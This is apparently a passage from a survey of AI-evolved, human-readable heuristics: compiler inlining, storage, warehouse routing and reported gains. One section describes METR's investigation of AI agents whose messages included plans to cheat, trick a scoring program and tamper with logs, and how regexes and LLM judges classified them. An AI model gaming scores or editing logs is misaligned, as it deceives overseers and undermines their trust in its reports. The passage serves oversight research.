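Like c12, the heuristic is readable but contains parts that do almost nothing, which can mislead a reader about what matters. Chen and colleagues list exact type matches among the signals it uses. But LLVM requires the arguments of such a call to have the declared types, so every argument gets the 7 points, and more than a dozen lines for mismatched types never run. Another line adds 80 to the threshold for functions with a single use. It hardly ever changes a decision, because the earlier rule has already inlined those with up to 150 instructions, and a longer one has a size of at least 151 against a threshold of 105 before any other bonuses. Several comments also begin with "Crazy Idea", which is left over from the search and doesn't help a maintainer.

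Google already had a neural network for the same decision, so this is the closest comparison between a readable program and a network in actual use. Across more than ten production programs, the evolved heuristic reduced size by 8.79 percent on average and the network by 8.52 percent. In four monthly snapshots of the search application, the heuristic's reduction stayed between 5.75 and 5.95 percent, slightly better than the network's. However, Google had trained the network about two years earlier, and the earlier training methods were based on the size of separately compiled pieces, whereas Magellan used the size of the finished program. The small difference could come from the newer benchmark or the better measure rather than from using code instead of a network.

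Making programs faster was harder. Starting from a heuristic that never inlines, Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled when programs were still 2.4 percent slower than with LLVM's heuristic, and Gemini 3 Pro had not beaten LLVM after about a week. When Chen and colleagues started Gemini 3 Pro from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best heuristic instead, the search reached a gain of 0.61 percent.

That program has ten tuned numbers, including a bonus of 97 for functions with vector instructions and a size limit of 9,207 for the calling function. Two of the ten are at the top of the range the optimiser could choose from, so a wider range might have given better results. Another of the ten is 22, which the program subtracts from the threshold when a function calls itself. The surrounding code has already rejected all such calls, so the subtraction never happens. An engineer could find and delete that line by reading the file,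 but could not find a useless weight in a neural network in a similar way.

Another decision is the order in which the compiler assigns values to the processor's fast storage. Here the search ended with a function that returns the same constant for every value, which makes it very easy to simulate. On a large production workload, it was 0.15 percent worse than the elaborate hand-written rule.

Chen and colleagues say engineers can ship and maintain such code like any other compiler code, but they warn that compact code is not necessarily easy to maintain. LLVM's heuristic balances speed and size, and they do not know whether an evolved heuristic with the same scope would stay short. They do not report that any Google compiler now uses either inlining heuristic. *AI-PROPELLER* (Ananda, Gupta and Grossman, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve on a related problem, the order in which parts of a finished program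 are placed in memory.

### Storage, warehouses and circuits

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues listed further uses. AlphaEvolve refined the heuristics that Spanner, Google's distributed database, uses to merge files, which reduced the amount of data written per request by 20 percent. In two days it found rules for what to delete from a cache, which had previously taken months. It also provided ideas for compiler strategies that shrank software by nearly 9 percent. This is close to Magellan's 8.79 percent, and five of Magellan's eight developers are in the acknowledgements, but Google doesn't identify the program.

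FM Logistic, which runs warehouses in over 14 countries, used AlphaEvolve to plan the tours of workers who collect cartons on electric trucks. Google Cloud says the company's earlier method assigned work step by step and so could not coordinate routes well across the whole warehouse. The new method improved routing efficiency by 10.4 percent and saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. In a statement that Google Cloud published, the company's chief information officer credits it with faster deliveries, better working conditions and less wear on the vehicles, but does not mention readability.

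Several other entries on the list are not transparent programs. For the bank Klarna, AlphaEvolve sped up the training of a large neural network, and for electricity grids it improved a network that proposes solutions. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, praises an evolved chip circuit as "counterintuitive yet efficient". Engineers can check a circuit, like a packing of circles, without understanding the idea behind it. A scheduling heuristic has no right answers to check against, so its engineers have more reason to understand it.

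### Regexes in METR's investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the Hugging Face incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and had to sort more than 70,000 messages and files that AI agents had exchanged. They and their AI agents wrote regexes to do this because, according to Kumar and colleagues, language models judged too charitably.

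A charitable judge's errors lean one way, so they do not cancel out over thousands of messages. If 30 percent of the messages contain plans to cheat and the judge labels a third of those harmless, the investigators will report 20 percent however many messages they process. Regexes also make mistakes, but a person can read a regex and see which mistakes to expect. For example, the invented pattern `(edit|delete).*log` matches "edit the log before the run ends", but it also matches "do not edit the log" and misses "wipe the record". The AI agents' bias could still have influenced which patterns they suggested, but the investigators could read every pattern.

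Speed was probably not the deciding factor, since OpenAI gave the investigators unusually high usage limits on its models. Wijk and colleagues warn that their classifier was especially unreliable at telling attempts to trick the scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, and they merged the two categories in one chart. A message about editing a log to fool the scoring program belongs in both, so a human reader might also have struggled to separate them.

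### How much weight the reports can bear

The table lists the reports that give a figure for a named program.

| Program | Printed code | Reported benefit | Where the benefit was measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borg scheduling function | yes | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Google's whole fleet |
| Gemini matrix heuristic | no | 23% faster operation, 1% shorter training | Google's own chips |
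| Magellan, size | yes | 5.23% smaller program | an internal application |
| Magellan, speed | yes | 0.61% faster program | the compiler clang |
| Spanner heuristics | no | 20% less data written | not stated |
| FM Logistic routing | no | 10.4% better routing | not stated |

The figure in every row comes from the program's developer or from a customer whose statement the developer published, and none of the reports includes an independent check. Magellan's speed result would be the easiest to check, because LLVM and clang are open source and the heuristic is in the paper, though Google built them with its internal tools. The scheduling result is the best measured, since Novikov and colleagues followed the function from a simulator into real use. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) find in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* that the size of reported gains in this kind of work depends on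 whether researchers measured them in a simulator, on a real cluster or in production.

Companies also choose which results to publish. Google describes its 2026 list as AlphaEvolve's most significant results and does not say how many projects produced nothing useful. Chen and colleagues are more open and describe the searches that failed to beat LLVM. METR's investigators had no search tool to promote, so their preference for regexes is more informative than a vendor's would be, although it concerns only one investigation.

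The evidence on readability in these reports shows only what engineers wanted. None of the reports gives the number of faults found by reading the code or the hours engineers saved when repairing it. They also don't compare a readable program with an unreadable one built with the same data, measure of success and effort. Magellan's comparison with the neural network comes closest, but the two differ in age and training target as well as in form.
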